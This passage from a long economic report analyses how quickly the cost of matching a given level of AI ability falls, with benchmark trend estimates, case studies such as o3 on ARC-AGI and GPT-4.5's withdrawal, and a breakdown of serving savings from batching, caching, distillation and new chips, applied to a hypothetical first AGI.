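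Costs fell by 39% to 43% a quarter (7- to 10-fold a year) on the game puzzles and by 50% to 52% (16- to 19-fold) on mathematics. The rate depended more on how long ago a level was first reached than on the subject. When a model first reached a new level, the cost of matching it was falling by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later it was falling by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. These last two rates are averages over the five benchmarks, and the slowdown is clear in only three of them.

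If the rate slowed evenly over the two years, the cost of a newly reached level of ability would fall about 37-fold in the first year and 9-fold in the second. That is about 350-fold in total, compared with 169-fold at a constant 13-fold a year. A forecast that uses the average rate from the start would therefore underestimate how fast the cost falls at first, and overestimate it over a longer period.

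Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. Pplware notes that the report does not test this explanation. Another possibility is that the first model to reach a level usually comes from a developer who wants the highest score and pays little attention to cost. The series then starts with an unusually wasteful model, so the first savings are easy. Both explanations would probably apply to a first AGI.

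Roodman also compares AI with earlier technologies. Converted to halving times, the comparison looks like this:

| Technology | Period | Yearly cost factor | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed score | 2023–2026 | 13 | 3.2 months |
| DNA sequencing | 2001–2025 | 1.84 | 14 months |
| Computing | 1940–2001 | 1.51 | 20 months |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 1991–2024 | 1.16 | 4.7 years |
| US household electricity | 1892–1973 | 1.05 | 14 years |

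The other series run for decades and mostly track the market price of one fairly uniform product. The AI series covers about three years and switches to a different product whenever a cheaper one reaches the score. According to Pplware, the report acknowledges this difference and cautions that real users save less because they do not keep switching to the cheapest model. Roodman and his co-author still consider it indisputable that the price has fallen very quickly.

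### Why the estimates disagree

The table lists the main estimates. Some are for particular levels of ability and others are averages, so they don't all measure the same quantity.

| Estimate | Data | Cost measured | Yearly cost factor | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, slowest level | 2023–2024 | Per token | 9 | 3.8 months |
| Epoch AI, GPT-4's level on science | 2023–2024 | Per token | 40 | 2.3 months |
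| Epoch AI, fastest level | 2024 | Per token | 900 | 1.2 months |
| *The Price of Progress*, overall | 2024–2025 | Whole test | 5 to 10 | 5.2 to 3.6 months |
| *The Price of Progress*, algorithms only | 2024–2025 | Whole test | 3 | 7.6 months |
| WeirdML coding problems | 2023–2025 | Per task | 65 | 2.0 months |
| Roodman, average | 2023–2026 | Per question | 13 | 3.2 months |
| Roodman, newly reached level | 2023–2026 | Per question | 75 | 1.9 months |
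| Roodman, two-year-old level | 2023–2026 | Per question | 4.7 | 5.4 months |

A small change in the chosen level of ability can make a large difference to how fast its price appears to fall. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, the price of matching GPT-3.5's score of 64.8% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell about 16-fold a year, while the price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo's 68.0% fell about 9-fold. This is largely because the first trend starts at $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and includes OpenAI's cut to $2 in March 2023, while the second starts after that cut.

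The same price cut is included in a well-known figure from Stanford's *AI Index 2025*, which PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* repeats. The price of GPT-3.5-level performance fell more than 280-fold in about two years, from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens. That cut was tenfold and came in the first few months, so it accounts for a large part of the fall.

Token counts explain some of the gap between Epoch AI's 2025 estimates and those in *The Price of Progress*. Reasoning models can be cheap per token but still expensive to run because they use many tokens. *The Price of Progress* also notes that its data start later, so they miss the early period when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and that it includes nearly ten times as many models for each benchmark.

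Small models that do especially well on tests can make prices seem to fall faster than they would for ordinary work. Phi 4, a small model from Microsoft, sets the final price in 9 of the 21 trends in Epoch AI's 2025 data, including the one in which the price of GPT-4o's level on science questions fell 900-fold a year. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, the cheapest model at GPT-4o's level was Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The price of that level on Chatbot Arena fell about 180-fold a year, a fifth of the rate on the science test.

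Developers may also train their models specifically to do well on popular benchmarks, which the Epoch AI report calls "benchmark-maxxing". According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, this practice cannot explain the whole fall in cost. That seems right, since costs also fell quickly on Chatbot Arena, which has no answer key. But benchmark-maxxing could easily account for part of the difference between a 5-fold fall and a 13-fold one.

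### When price and cost move apart

All these studies use prices because outsiders can see them. OpenAI's 80% cut to the price of GPT-5.6 Luna immediately made the model's abilities five times cheaper, which is equal to seven and a half months of progress at Roodman's average rate. Better software may have made the cut possible, or OpenAI may have accepted a lower margin. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze prices within the same six weeks in 2026, which looks more like competition than three simultaneous technical advances.

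Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's summary, suggested that investors have been subsidising users, and that the curve would be much flatter if it included AI companies' losses. This would be true if companies were losing more on each answer over time, but Anthropic's accounts show that its cost of serving customers fell about sixfold as a share of revenue in the year to early 2026. If Anthropic's price for a given ability had fallen 13-fold in that year, and its margin on that ability had changed in line with the company's average, its cost would have fallen nearly 80-fold.

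This does not answer the question for the whole industry, because Anthropic rarely sells the cheapest model at a given level of ability. Small models from competing providers may have much thinner margins. Much of the loss Lehr has in mind also comes from training and research, which are not part of the cost of running a finished model.

Models that people can run at home provide a check that does not rely on developers' prices. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several measures. The card's owner pays for hardware and electricity, which no AI company can subsidise. So a large part of the fall in prices must come from a real fall in running costs, at least for the abilities that these tests measure.

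### A rate for long, hard and newly possible work

A first AGI would by definition reach a new level of ability, and costs have fallen fastest for new levels. Roodman estimates that their cost falls 75-fold a year, and the MIT team estimates a 31-fold annual fall for the highest scores on science questions. At either rate, the cost of running an AGI would fall by about 97% to 99% in the first year.

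But the tests behind these rates consist mostly of short questions with known answers, where a mistake doesn't affect later work. In a long job, mistakes add up. Suppose a job has 100 steps, and one wrong step ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will succeed at about 90% of such jobs, while a cheaper model that gets each step right 99% of the time will succeed at about 37%. On a test of single steps, the two would score almost the same, so the cheaper model would seem to offer the same ability for less money.

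Easier tests can also give faster rates within the same subject. A 2025 study by Erol and colleagues, cited in *The Price of Progress*, estimated that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on the MATH-500 mathematics test but only 3.2-fold on the harder AIME. Difficulty does not always have this effect, since the MIT team's own estimate is higher for its mock AIME than for the science questions. Still, a rate taken from an easy test may be several times too high for a hard one.

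An AGI has to do nearly everything, so its cost depends most on the abilities that are slowest to become cheap. Suppose half of its cost at launch goes on work that becomes 13 times cheaper each year, and the other half on work that becomes only twice as cheap. The total cost falls 3.5-fold in the first year but only another 2.3-fold in the second, because by then the slower-falling part makes up nearly all of what remains. The average of five benchmarks would therefore suggest a much faster fall than the buyer of an AGI would see.

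A commenter on Roodman and Bye's summary raised the related objection that, in real use, the buyer also pays for retries and human checking, so the cost of a completed task should fall much more slowly than the cost of a benchmark score. In the earlier example of GPT-5 on 45-minute tasks, a completed task cost $65, mostly for checking. If the model became 13 times cheaper but no more reliable, a completed task would still cost about $47. More reliable models would reduce that further, but a fixed-score study does not measure whether reliability improves.

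SWE-bench Verified comes closest to long work in these studies, and its estimated 4.7-fold fall in cost has a very wide interval. WeirdML suggests a much faster rate for coding, but it gives a model only five tries at each problem, and a program can score the result. Neither benchmark involves weeks of work or much judgement about what to do.

A reasonable central estimate is therefore that the running cost of a first AGI would fall about 5-fold a year. This is close to the MIT estimate for algorithms and chips together, and at the low end of the 5- to 10-fold range that Epoch AI suggested in its reply to Ord. A plausible range is 2- to 20-fold, which means the cost would halve every 12 months at the slow end and in just under 3 months at the fast end. This range is a judgement, since no study has followed the cost of completing long, hard jobs over several years. Roodman's 13-fold is well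 within it and would be a better central estimate if small models turn out to copy an AGI's work as easily as they have learned to answer test questions.

The actual cost would probably fall in steps. After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, the lowest price for matching its performance on the science questions did not change until November. The developer of a first AGI could similarly wait most of a year for the first substantial saving, and then get several years' worth of savings from one new model.

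## How long particular expensive systems stayed expensive

The averages in the previous section cover many models, so they give little information about how users of a particular system come to pay less. They may pay less because the developer cuts the system's price or because a cheaper model matches it. The developer can also withdraw the system, sometimes before anything cheaper can do the same work.

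Developers seldom change the prices of old models. OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, and still charged those rates in 2025, when much better models cost far less. Anthropic likewise kept Claude 3 Opus at its launch price of $15 and $75. Most of the fall in the cost of a given level of ability therefore comes from newer models, and before switching, customers have to check that the new model does their work as well as the old one did.

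### o3's score on ARC-AGI

The o3 result that worried Kidd came from a preview version, which OpenAI let the non-profit ARC Prize test on its ARC-AGI puzzles in December 2024. At the high setting, the model scored 87.5%, trying each puzzle 1,024 times and using about 57 million tokens per puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

OpenAI had not set a price for this model, so ARC Prize estimated its cost by applying the prices of other OpenAI models to the same 57 million tokens per puzzle. It first used the $60 per million that OpenAI charged for o1's output, which gave about $3,400 per puzzle. In March 2025 it switched to the price of o1-pro, which was ten times as high. Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* reported that, at this price, each puzzle might have cost up to $30,000. In December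 2025 ARC Prize switched to the $80 per million that OpenAI charged for o3-pro, which lowered the estimate to $4,560.

The latest estimate is probably the best of the three because, of the models OpenAI has sold, o3-pro is the most similar to the preview. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle, so the preview cost about 900 times as much as a person.

Almost a year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle, according to an ARC Prize post that Willison (2025) quotes in *GPT-5.2*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) describes this as a cost reduction of roughly 390 times. The reduction would be about 290 times using ARC Prize's first estimate of o3's cost, and about 2,600 times using its second.

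This saving came entirely from using fewer tokens. GPT-5.2 Pro's output cost $168 per million tokens, about twice the rate that ARC Prize applied to o3. At that price, $11.64 per puzzle buys at most 69,000 output tokens, so GPT-5.2 Pro must have used less than 1/800 as many tokens per puzzle as the o3 preview. Much of o3's cost at launch came from hundreds of repeated attempts.

In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at $0.52 per puzzle, about a tenth of what ARC Prize had paid people. If the threshold is $5 per puzzle, o3's high score stayed expensive for 12 to 14 months after the preview.

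The preview's low setting, with six attempts per puzzle, scored 75.7% for $26. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a forum post, reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% for $0.49 in November 2025, so that level of performance became cheaper than a person within 11 months. The high setting cost 175 times as much at launch, but going by these dates, its level took at most a few months longer to become cheaper than a person, as the formula for the expensive period predicts.

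Nobody outside OpenAI's testing programme could buy the expensive preview in the meantime, and OpenAI in effect withdrew it before selling it and replaced it later. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model, which scored only 41% at its low setting and 53% at its medium setting, The Decoder reported.

The replacements also did well on tests other than puzzles. When OpenAI announced o3, it reported 87.7% on GPQA Diamond and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, the science and software tests described earlier. A year later it reported 93.2% on GPQA Diamond for GPT-5.2 Pro and 80% on SWE-bench Verified for GPT-5.2 Thinking, a cheaper version. OpenAI's own figures therefore suggest that later models broadly matched the preview, but the 390-fold saving applies only to ARC-AGI.

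The cost also fell quickly on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of the same kind of puzzles. In late 2025 ARC Prize verified a system from the company Poetiq that ran Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly and had it improve its answers. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system scored 54% at $31 per puzzle. A few months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% at $0.96 per puzzle without Poetiq's system.

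### Price cuts for the same model

In June 2025, eight weeks after releasing o3, OpenAI cut the model's price by 80%, from $10 to $2 per million input tokens and from $40 to $8 per million output tokens. The company said it was serving the same model with more efficient software. ARC Prize retested it and found no change in performance.

In 2026, OpenAI made a price cut of the same size to GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of three models it had announced together. Luna originally cost $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026). On July 30 these prices fell to $0.20 and $1.20. The cut came three weeks after the launch, while such cuts often take months, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026).

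OpenAI attributes the lower price to efficiency. Its *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) claims that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models, cut its own serving cost by 20% by rewriting some of the low-level software that runs it, and that Sol's experiments made token generation over 15% more efficient. If these savings are separate, they reduce the cost by about 30% in total, far short of 80%.

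OpenAI also mentions better use of its hardware and years of earlier work. But it cut the price of GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle model, by only 20% and left Sol's unchanged, though shared improvements should have made all three cheaper to run. So at least part of Luna's cut probably reflected a lower profit margin or corrected a launch price that was too high. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* places the model roughly in the "nano" tier of earlier families, and GPT-5 nano cost just $0.05 and $0.40 at its 2025 launch. Axios also points to competition from cheaper Chinese open-weight models.

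Both of these cuts came within two months of launch, so they are better evidence that launch prices can be too high than that models keep getting cheaper as they age. The developer of a first AGI could also start with a high price while it learned what customers would pay and how to run the system efficiently.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $2.50 and $10 for its standard model, GPT-4o. OpenAI called GPT-4.5 very large and compute-intensive. It warned at launch that it might not offer the model to developers for long, because it had to balance serving current models against building new ones.

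In April, 46 days after launching GPT-4.5, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 at $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, and announced that developers would lose access to GPT-4.5 on July 14. It said it was withdrawing GPT-4.5 because GPT-4.1 performed similarly or better on many key abilities, with much lower cost and latency. It also said that GPT-4.5 had been a research preview to learn about a large, expensive model.

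GPT-4.1's output price was about one-nineteenth of GPT-4.5's, but it did not fully replace the older model. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4.1 did much better on software and slightly worse on GPQA Diamond. Developers who had chosen GPT-4.5 for its prose had to find something else. OpenAI acknowledged that developers valued the model's writing, humour and nuance, and promised to bring those qualities to later models.

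OpenAI sold developers access to GPT-4.5 for less than five months and never cut its price. The company that builds the first AGI could withdraw it just as quickly if the company was short of chips. Outside firms might then never get to use the AGI at an affordable price, even though the company could keep running it for its own research.

### Anthropic's Mythos-class models

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations, mainly to find and fix security flaws in software. Once their free credits ran out, these organisations would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but no one else could buy access at any price. Anthropic restricted access because the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit.

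In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, along with a restricted version called Claude Mythos 5. Sherwood News reported that Anthropic switched off both models worldwide days later, after the Trump administration ordered it to suspend access for foreign nationals. Fable 5 was back in use by early August, when Willison published an article on making a game with it. Customers had lost access for reasons unrelated to running costs.

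By November Fable 5.2 cost $8 and $40, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview seven months earlier. That is equivalent to about a 7-fold fall per year. The saving per task was probably smaller, and there may have been none, because Fable 5.2 used so many tokens on Artificial Analysis's index.

Claude Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token as Fable 5.2. If it could do everything that Mythos Preview could, the list price of that level of capability would have fallen more than sixfold in under eight months, but the lower price does not prove that it can. The public models also have built-in restrictions on dangerous uses, so ordinary customers cannot buy a full replacement for the security work that made Mythos Preview famous, however capable the underlying models are.

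### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol

The shortest interval followed OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Within a month, OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Sol came close to Astra's performance at about a fifth of the cost. This is the company's own claim, but a fivefold saving is plausible because in the next generation, GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much per token as GPT-6.2 Astra.

But a small gap in performance can account for most of the difference in cost, as it did between the two settings of the o3 preview. A job that needs everything Astra can do stays expensive even when a cheaper model almost matches Astra, and checking for the cheaper model's few extra mistakes could use up the saving.

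ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* provides an independent launch cost for comparison with later models. Astra scored 62.7% for about $26,000 on a test that requires a model to explore unfamiliar interactive environments and work out what to do. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's own methods for managing long contexts, so the score a cheaper successor would have to match also depends on the surrounding software.

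### Deep Blue

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997 by 3.5 points to 2.5. It used 480 special-purpose chess chips and examined around 200 million positions a second. IBM declined a rematch and retired the machine.

Chess programs on commercial servers drew matches with Vladimir Kramnik in 2002 and Kasparov in 2003. In December 2006 the program Deep Fritz beat Kramnik, then the world champion, 4–2 on a personal computer with two processors. It examined about 8 million positions a second, one twenty-fifth as many as Deep Blue, so better software must have made up for much of the difference in hardware. The comparison is rough because the matches were short, the opponents were different, and Kramnik lost one game by overlooking a checkmate in one move.

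IBM never sold Deep Blue, so it had no market price. If it cost $5 million to build and the computer that beat Kramnik cost $5,000, the cost fell a thousandfold in about nine and a half years, or about 2-fold a year. The rate would be 1.7-fold a year if Deep Blue cost $1 million and 2.4-fold if it cost $20 million, so it does not depend much on the $5 million guess.

Deep Blue shows that a famous and expensive result can take years to become cheap. But IBM had little reason to build a cheaper version once the machine had won the match it was built to win. An AGI that could do paid work would give its developer and every rival a much stronger reason to reduce the cost.

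### Comparing the cases

The table compares these cases, using output prices for tokens. It gives no yearly factor for intervals of two months or less, because extrapolating from them makes no sense. OpenAI says the cost fell fivefold in the month between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and at that rate it would fall 244-million-fold in a year.

| Expensive system and what followed | Launch cost | Later cost | Months between | Yearly factor | Match on more than one test? |
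|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, high setting; GPT-5.2 Pro | $4,560 per puzzle | $11.64 | 12 | 390 | Yes, by OpenAI's figures |
| o3 preview, high setting; Gemini 3.1 Pro | $4,560 per puzzle | $0.52 | 14 | 2,400 | Probably |
| o3 preview, low setting; Gemini 3 Pro | $26 per puzzle | $0.49 | 11 | 75 | Probably |
| o3, repriced | $40 per million tokens | $8 | 2 | – | Same model |
| GPT-4.5, withdrawn; GPT-4.1 | $150 per million tokens | $8 | 1.5 | – | In part, by OpenAI's figures |
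| Mythos Preview; Fable 5.2 | $125 per million tokens | $40 | 7 | 7 | Probably, except restricted uses |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, repriced | $6 per million tokens | $1.20 | 1 | – | Same model |
| GPT-6 Astra; GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | About 20% | Under 1 | – | Close, by OpenAI's account |
| Deep Blue, retired; Deep Fritz | $5 million (assumed) | $5,000 (assumed) | 115 | 2 | Chess only |

In every case except Deep Blue, a much cheaper option was available within 14 months, although for GPT-4.5 and the Mythos class it may not have been able to do everything the original could. The largest savings came from replacing the original system.

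These cases are not a fair sample, because people notice and write about dramatic price falls more than abilities that stay expensive or disappear with the model that had them. The quality of GPT-4.5's prose, for example, gets less attention because no standard test measures how much it costs to match.

The yearly factors also depend on the starting point. The factor is 2,400 from the o3 preview's high setting to Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only about 29 from the low setting to the same model, even though Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored much better. The factor of 2,400 therefore mostly reflects how inefficient the high setting was.

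### Why one test is weak evidence about an AGI

A developer can improve a model on one test without improving it much at other work. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize said at the time that passing the test did not mean reaching AGI, and that o3 still failed some very easy tasks. It thought the preview might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2, even with a lot of computing, while a smart person would score over 95% without training.

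Later models have probably had even more exposure to this kind of puzzle. ARC-AGI puzzles are grids of numbers that stand for colours. When Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think worked on one, its reasoning used the right colours, although ARC Prize's instructions had not mentioned colours or the name of the test. Chollet and colleagues conclude that models are now overfitting to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, so their scores overstate how well they would do on unfamiliar problems, though the researchers cannot tell whether developers did this on purpose or how much it helps. Any such advantage would make the fall in the cost of solving these puzzles since 2024 overstate the fall in the cost of general reasoning.

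The Tiny Recursive Model, a specialised network with just 7 million parameters, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, which is between the scores of the released version of o3 at its low and medium settings. Judged on this test alone, it would be an extremely cheap replacement for o3, but it cannot write a program or answer a question about law.

The saving was smaller on a broader set of tests. On ARC-AGI-1, Gemini 3.1 Pro cost 22 times less per puzzle than GPT-5.2 Pro had about ten weeks earlier. On an index of ten tests, it beat GPT-5.2 and cost 2.6 times less to run ($892 instead of $2,304), according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The two savings are not perfectly comparable because the ARC-AGI-1 result was for the more expensive Pro version of GPT-5.2.

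Gemini 3.1 Pro led on six of the ten tests in the index. But it scored only 40% on GDPval-AA, which tests agents on professional tasks, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 57%. It also came seventh in a ranking of coding models based on users' preferences. A company that chose it for its ARC-AGI score could have found other models better at ordinary office work.

The same caution applies to OpenAI's claims about GPT-5.6 Luna. The company says that Luna beat Claude Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at nearly 99% lower cost per task. That would be a roughly hundredfold saving over a model less than two months old, but it is one test, which OpenAI chose for an announcement about its own prices. OpenAI's broader and more modest claim is that Luna performs about as well as the leading models of a year earlier at roughly 6% of the cost, a fall of about 17-fold in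 a year.

Tests also stop separating cheap models from expensive ones when scores get close to 100%. In October 2026, AnotherWrapper's results page *ARC-AGI-1 Verified* (2026) listed GPT-6 Astra first with 98.5% and Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's line of fast, cheap models, second. Flash's rank shows that these puzzles have become easy for cheap models, but it does not show that Flash could replace Astra on a job that takes weeks.

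Cheaper models would probably match an AGI on some kinds of work well before others. AGI-level performance would then stay expensive longest for work that is difficult to test.

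## Where the savings come from, and what could slow them

The expensive systems in the previous section became cheap in different ways. OpenAI says it made o3 cheaper with better serving software, while GPT-5.2 Pro matched the o3 preview with less than 1/800 as many tokens. The developer of a first AGI would already be using some kinds of savings at launch, which would lower the launch cost. Only later savings could shorten the time it stays expensive.

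### Serving the same model for less

The largest saving comes from batching, in which the chips read the model's parameters from memory once to write the next token in many conversations. Epoch AI has worked out the effect for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. If each of B users sends an 8,000-token prompt and gets a 1,000-token answer, the rack needs roughly

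max(1.5B, 869 + 0.5B) milliseconds

to serve them all. The first term is the time for arithmetic and the second is the time for moving data. The 869 comes from reading the parameters 1,000 times, which takes equally long however many users share it.

With 100 users, the rack takes 919 milliseconds, or about 9 milliseconds per user. With 870 users, it takes about 1,300 milliseconds, or 1.5 per user, so each answer costs a sixth as much. Beyond that point, the speed of arithmetic is the limit, and a larger batch slows everyone down without making answers cheaper. A developer that ran just a few copies of its AGI would lose much of this saving.

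The next large use of memory is the KV cache, which stores the conversations. Kimi K2.6 compresses it to about 35 kilobytes per token. In Dean's example the cache took about 1.25 megabytes per token, 36 times as much, so his hypothetical chip could hold only 34 conversations of 262,000 tokens. The GB200 rack has less memory than that chip, but it can hold about 1,400 such conversations with Kimi K2.6. Some of the difference is because Dean's model is ten times larger. Compressing the cache also requires Kimi K2.6 to do three to four times as much arithmetic when it relates new tokens to earlier ones.

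Agents also save money by reusing text cached in earlier turns. OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to hundreds of models, reported in the finance newsletter OnlyCFO that the newest models it offers reuse cached text for 88% of their agent traffic, compared with 55% for models launched in spring 2025. At GPT-6.2 Astra's rates, that increase would cut the average price of input from $3.82 to $1.31 per million tokens, ignoring the charge for caching new text.

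The server must send each request to the chips that already hold the conversation, or process the text again. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) tested chips on recorded sessions of coding agents. One set-up, which divided its memory into four separate parts, reused 29% of the text when it could have reused 96%.

Chips can also work with less precise numbers. Rounding 16-bit parameters to 4 bits leaves a quarter as much data to read. Quilici and colleagues report that Nvidia's B300 chip with 4-bit numbers gave 12 times the performance per dollar of the older H100 on the model Qwen3.5, but this includes the gain from the newer chip. Kimi K2.6 already has 4-bit parameters, so going to one bit would cut the data read by at most another factor of four, and would probably make the model less accurate.

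In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large one checks them all in a single pass. The large model keeps the drafted tokens that match its own predictions, so it can produce several tokens each time it reads its parameters. Epoch AI estimates that good versions triple the speed of generating text at a given batch size. They don't speed up processing of the prompt, so total output rises only 1.6- to 2-fold.

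Sparse attention reduces computation in long conversations by comparing each new token with only a small selection of the earlier ones. Qwen3.5 uses a related method in which some layers keep a fixed-size summary instead of a growing cache. Epoch AI gives no separate figure for sparse attention, but its estimates for Kimi K2.6 suggest how large the savings could be. When prompts are 16 times longer (128,000 tokens instead of 8,000), the same chips can generate only a fortieth as many tokens. The extra length alone would cut output to a sixteenth, so more efficient attention could increase output by a factor of about 2.5.

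A developer would use most of these methods from the first day, because it already uses them to serve its other models. Some might not work at first for an AGI of unusual size or design. For example, Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, was too large for a single server of B200 chips. According to Quilici and colleagues, it performed very poorly on those chips until recently, because the popular serving program vLLM could not combine speculative decoding with the method it used to split the model between servers.

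Better software could also get more from the same chips. Epoch AI compared its calculations with 111 test runs of a nearly identical model and found that the chips achieved about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed. Better software could therefore at most about triple output, and in practice it would never reach that limit.

### Smaller models and shorter reasoning

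Distillation means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one's outputs. It comes too late to help at launch because the AGI must first produce the solutions used to train the smaller model. The smaller model could follow within a month or two if the developer began collecting those solutions during internal testing. Rivals would have to buy access to the AGI and collect their own outputs.

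Some already seem to do this on a large scale. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, and says this probably includes AI companies training on Claude's answers. That would be about $2 billion of the $33 billion in revenue over nine months, though nobody has said how much of it was for distillation. A developer that kept its AGI private would prevent rivals from distilling it but could still distill it itself.

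Developers can also train a model to reach the same answer with less reasoning. Epoch AI gives an example from FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting reached about the same score with 5 million. GPT-5.2 used 8.6 times fewer tokens, but each one cost a little over three times as much, so the total cost fell only about 3-fold.

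A 3-fold fall in cost over eight months is about 5-fold a year. This agrees with the central estimate for an AGI given earlier, but the support is weak because the comparison covers just two models at one fairly low score. Shorter reasoning would probably cut the cost of running a first AGI a lot, because its developer would have been trying to make it work at all, at whatever reasoning setting that took.

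The savings continue in ordinary commercial models. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic says Claude Opus 5.5 costs customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5, through lower prices and better efficiency. Anthropic also says it preserved its margins, which would mean its own cost per task fell by about 40% too.

### New chips and lower margins

Chips would keep improving after an AGI's launch, though buyers would have to wait for data centres to install them. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's next system, Vera Rubin, will have 2.2 times the agent capacity per chip, while Nvidia advertises up to 30 times as much output per megawatt. Nvidia's figure is for a model writing 160 tokens a second for each user, a speed at which an older system may be able to serve very few people at once. Neither figure accounts for the price of the new chips, and the study that separated the effects of algorithms,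 chips and competition assumed that the price of a given amount of chip performance falls by a factor of only about 1.43 each year.

Competition can lower the price without lowering the cost. At Anthropic's margin in early 2026, a price could fall nearly sevenfold before reaching the cost of serving customers. This drop could happen only once, and it would not help a developer that used the AGI for its own research.

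The developer would have good reason to keep its margin high for the first few months. OnlyCFO, in *Anthropic's S-1*, quotes Anthropic's disclosure that models released in the previous six months brought in over 80% of its third-quarter revenue. When revenue shifts to newer models that quickly, a developer has little time to earn back the cost of training each one.

The table shows which savings would probably remain after launch. The answers in the last two columns are judgements.

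| Source of savings | Size of the gain | In use at launch? | When more could arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batching | 6-fold, from 100 to 870 users | Yes, with enough copies | As the number of copies grows |
| Reusing stored text | 3-fold on input, from 55% to 88% reuse | Mostly | Weeks |
| Compressing stored text | Up to 36-fold less memory, across different models | Yes | With a new model |
| 4-bit numbers | 4-fold less to read than at 16 bits | Yes | Little left |
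| Speculative decoding | 1.6- to 2-fold | Usually | Weeks, for an unusual design |
| Sparse attention | Perhaps 2.5-fold at 128,000 tokens | Partly | With a new model |
| Distillation | No separate figure | No | One month to a year |
| Shorter reasoning | 8.6-fold fewer tokens in eight months | No | One month to a year |
| New chips | About 1.43-fold a year | No | A year or more |
| Lower margins | At most 7-fold, for buyers only | No | When a rival appears |

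The cost could fall 5-fold in the first year without an exceptional improvement in any of these. Suppose the developer halves the number of tokens per task, switches to a smaller model that costs a third less per token, gets 20% more output from better serving software and benefits from the usual 1.43-fold improvement in chips. The AGI would then be 2 × 1.5 × 1.2 × 1.43 ≈ 5.1 times cheaper to run. The fall would be 3.4-fold if the model could not get any smaller, and 2.6-fold if instead its reasoning could not get any shorter.

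### Whether a small model can replace a large one

Epoch AI thinks a model probably needs some minimum number of parameters to be a capable general agent, however well its developer distils it. An AGI might launch close to that minimum, leaving little room to shrink it. Roodman found that the cost of achieving a given score falls more slowly two years after a model first reaches it. This could be because replacement models are approaching their minimum size, but shrinking launch premiums would produce the same pattern.

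If an AGI had to be above some minimum size, the other savings would still be available. The cost per token might not stay high either, because many large models use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token. Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion of its trillion, and DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 49 billion of 1.6 trillion. A model could stay large enough to hold what an AGI has to know while doing less arithmetic per token. It would still need a lot of memory, but processing requests in large batches spreads that cost over many users.

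Current models are not obviously near such a limit. In May 2026, Kimi K2.6 scored close to what GPT-5 had scored the previous August on Epoch AI's index of general capability. It cost $4 per million output tokens, compared with $30 for GPT-5.5, which scored 8 points higher. Epoch guesses that Kimi K2.6 is much smaller than GPT-5.5.

Small models may be harder to make reliable. Epoch AI says heavily distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle, meaning they fail more often on work unlike their training. Some of the measured fall in cost may therefore come from models that could not replace the originals in real use. Epoch AI does not measure the size of this effect.

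On OpenRouter, open-weight models handle about 60% of tokens but only 26% of spending. At an average price of 14 cents per million tokens, that works out to about 6 cents for open-weight models and 26 cents for the rest. Customers can switch models with little effort, yet they still pay more than four times as much per token for 40% of their tokens. Many presumably find that the cheaper models can't do that work well enough.

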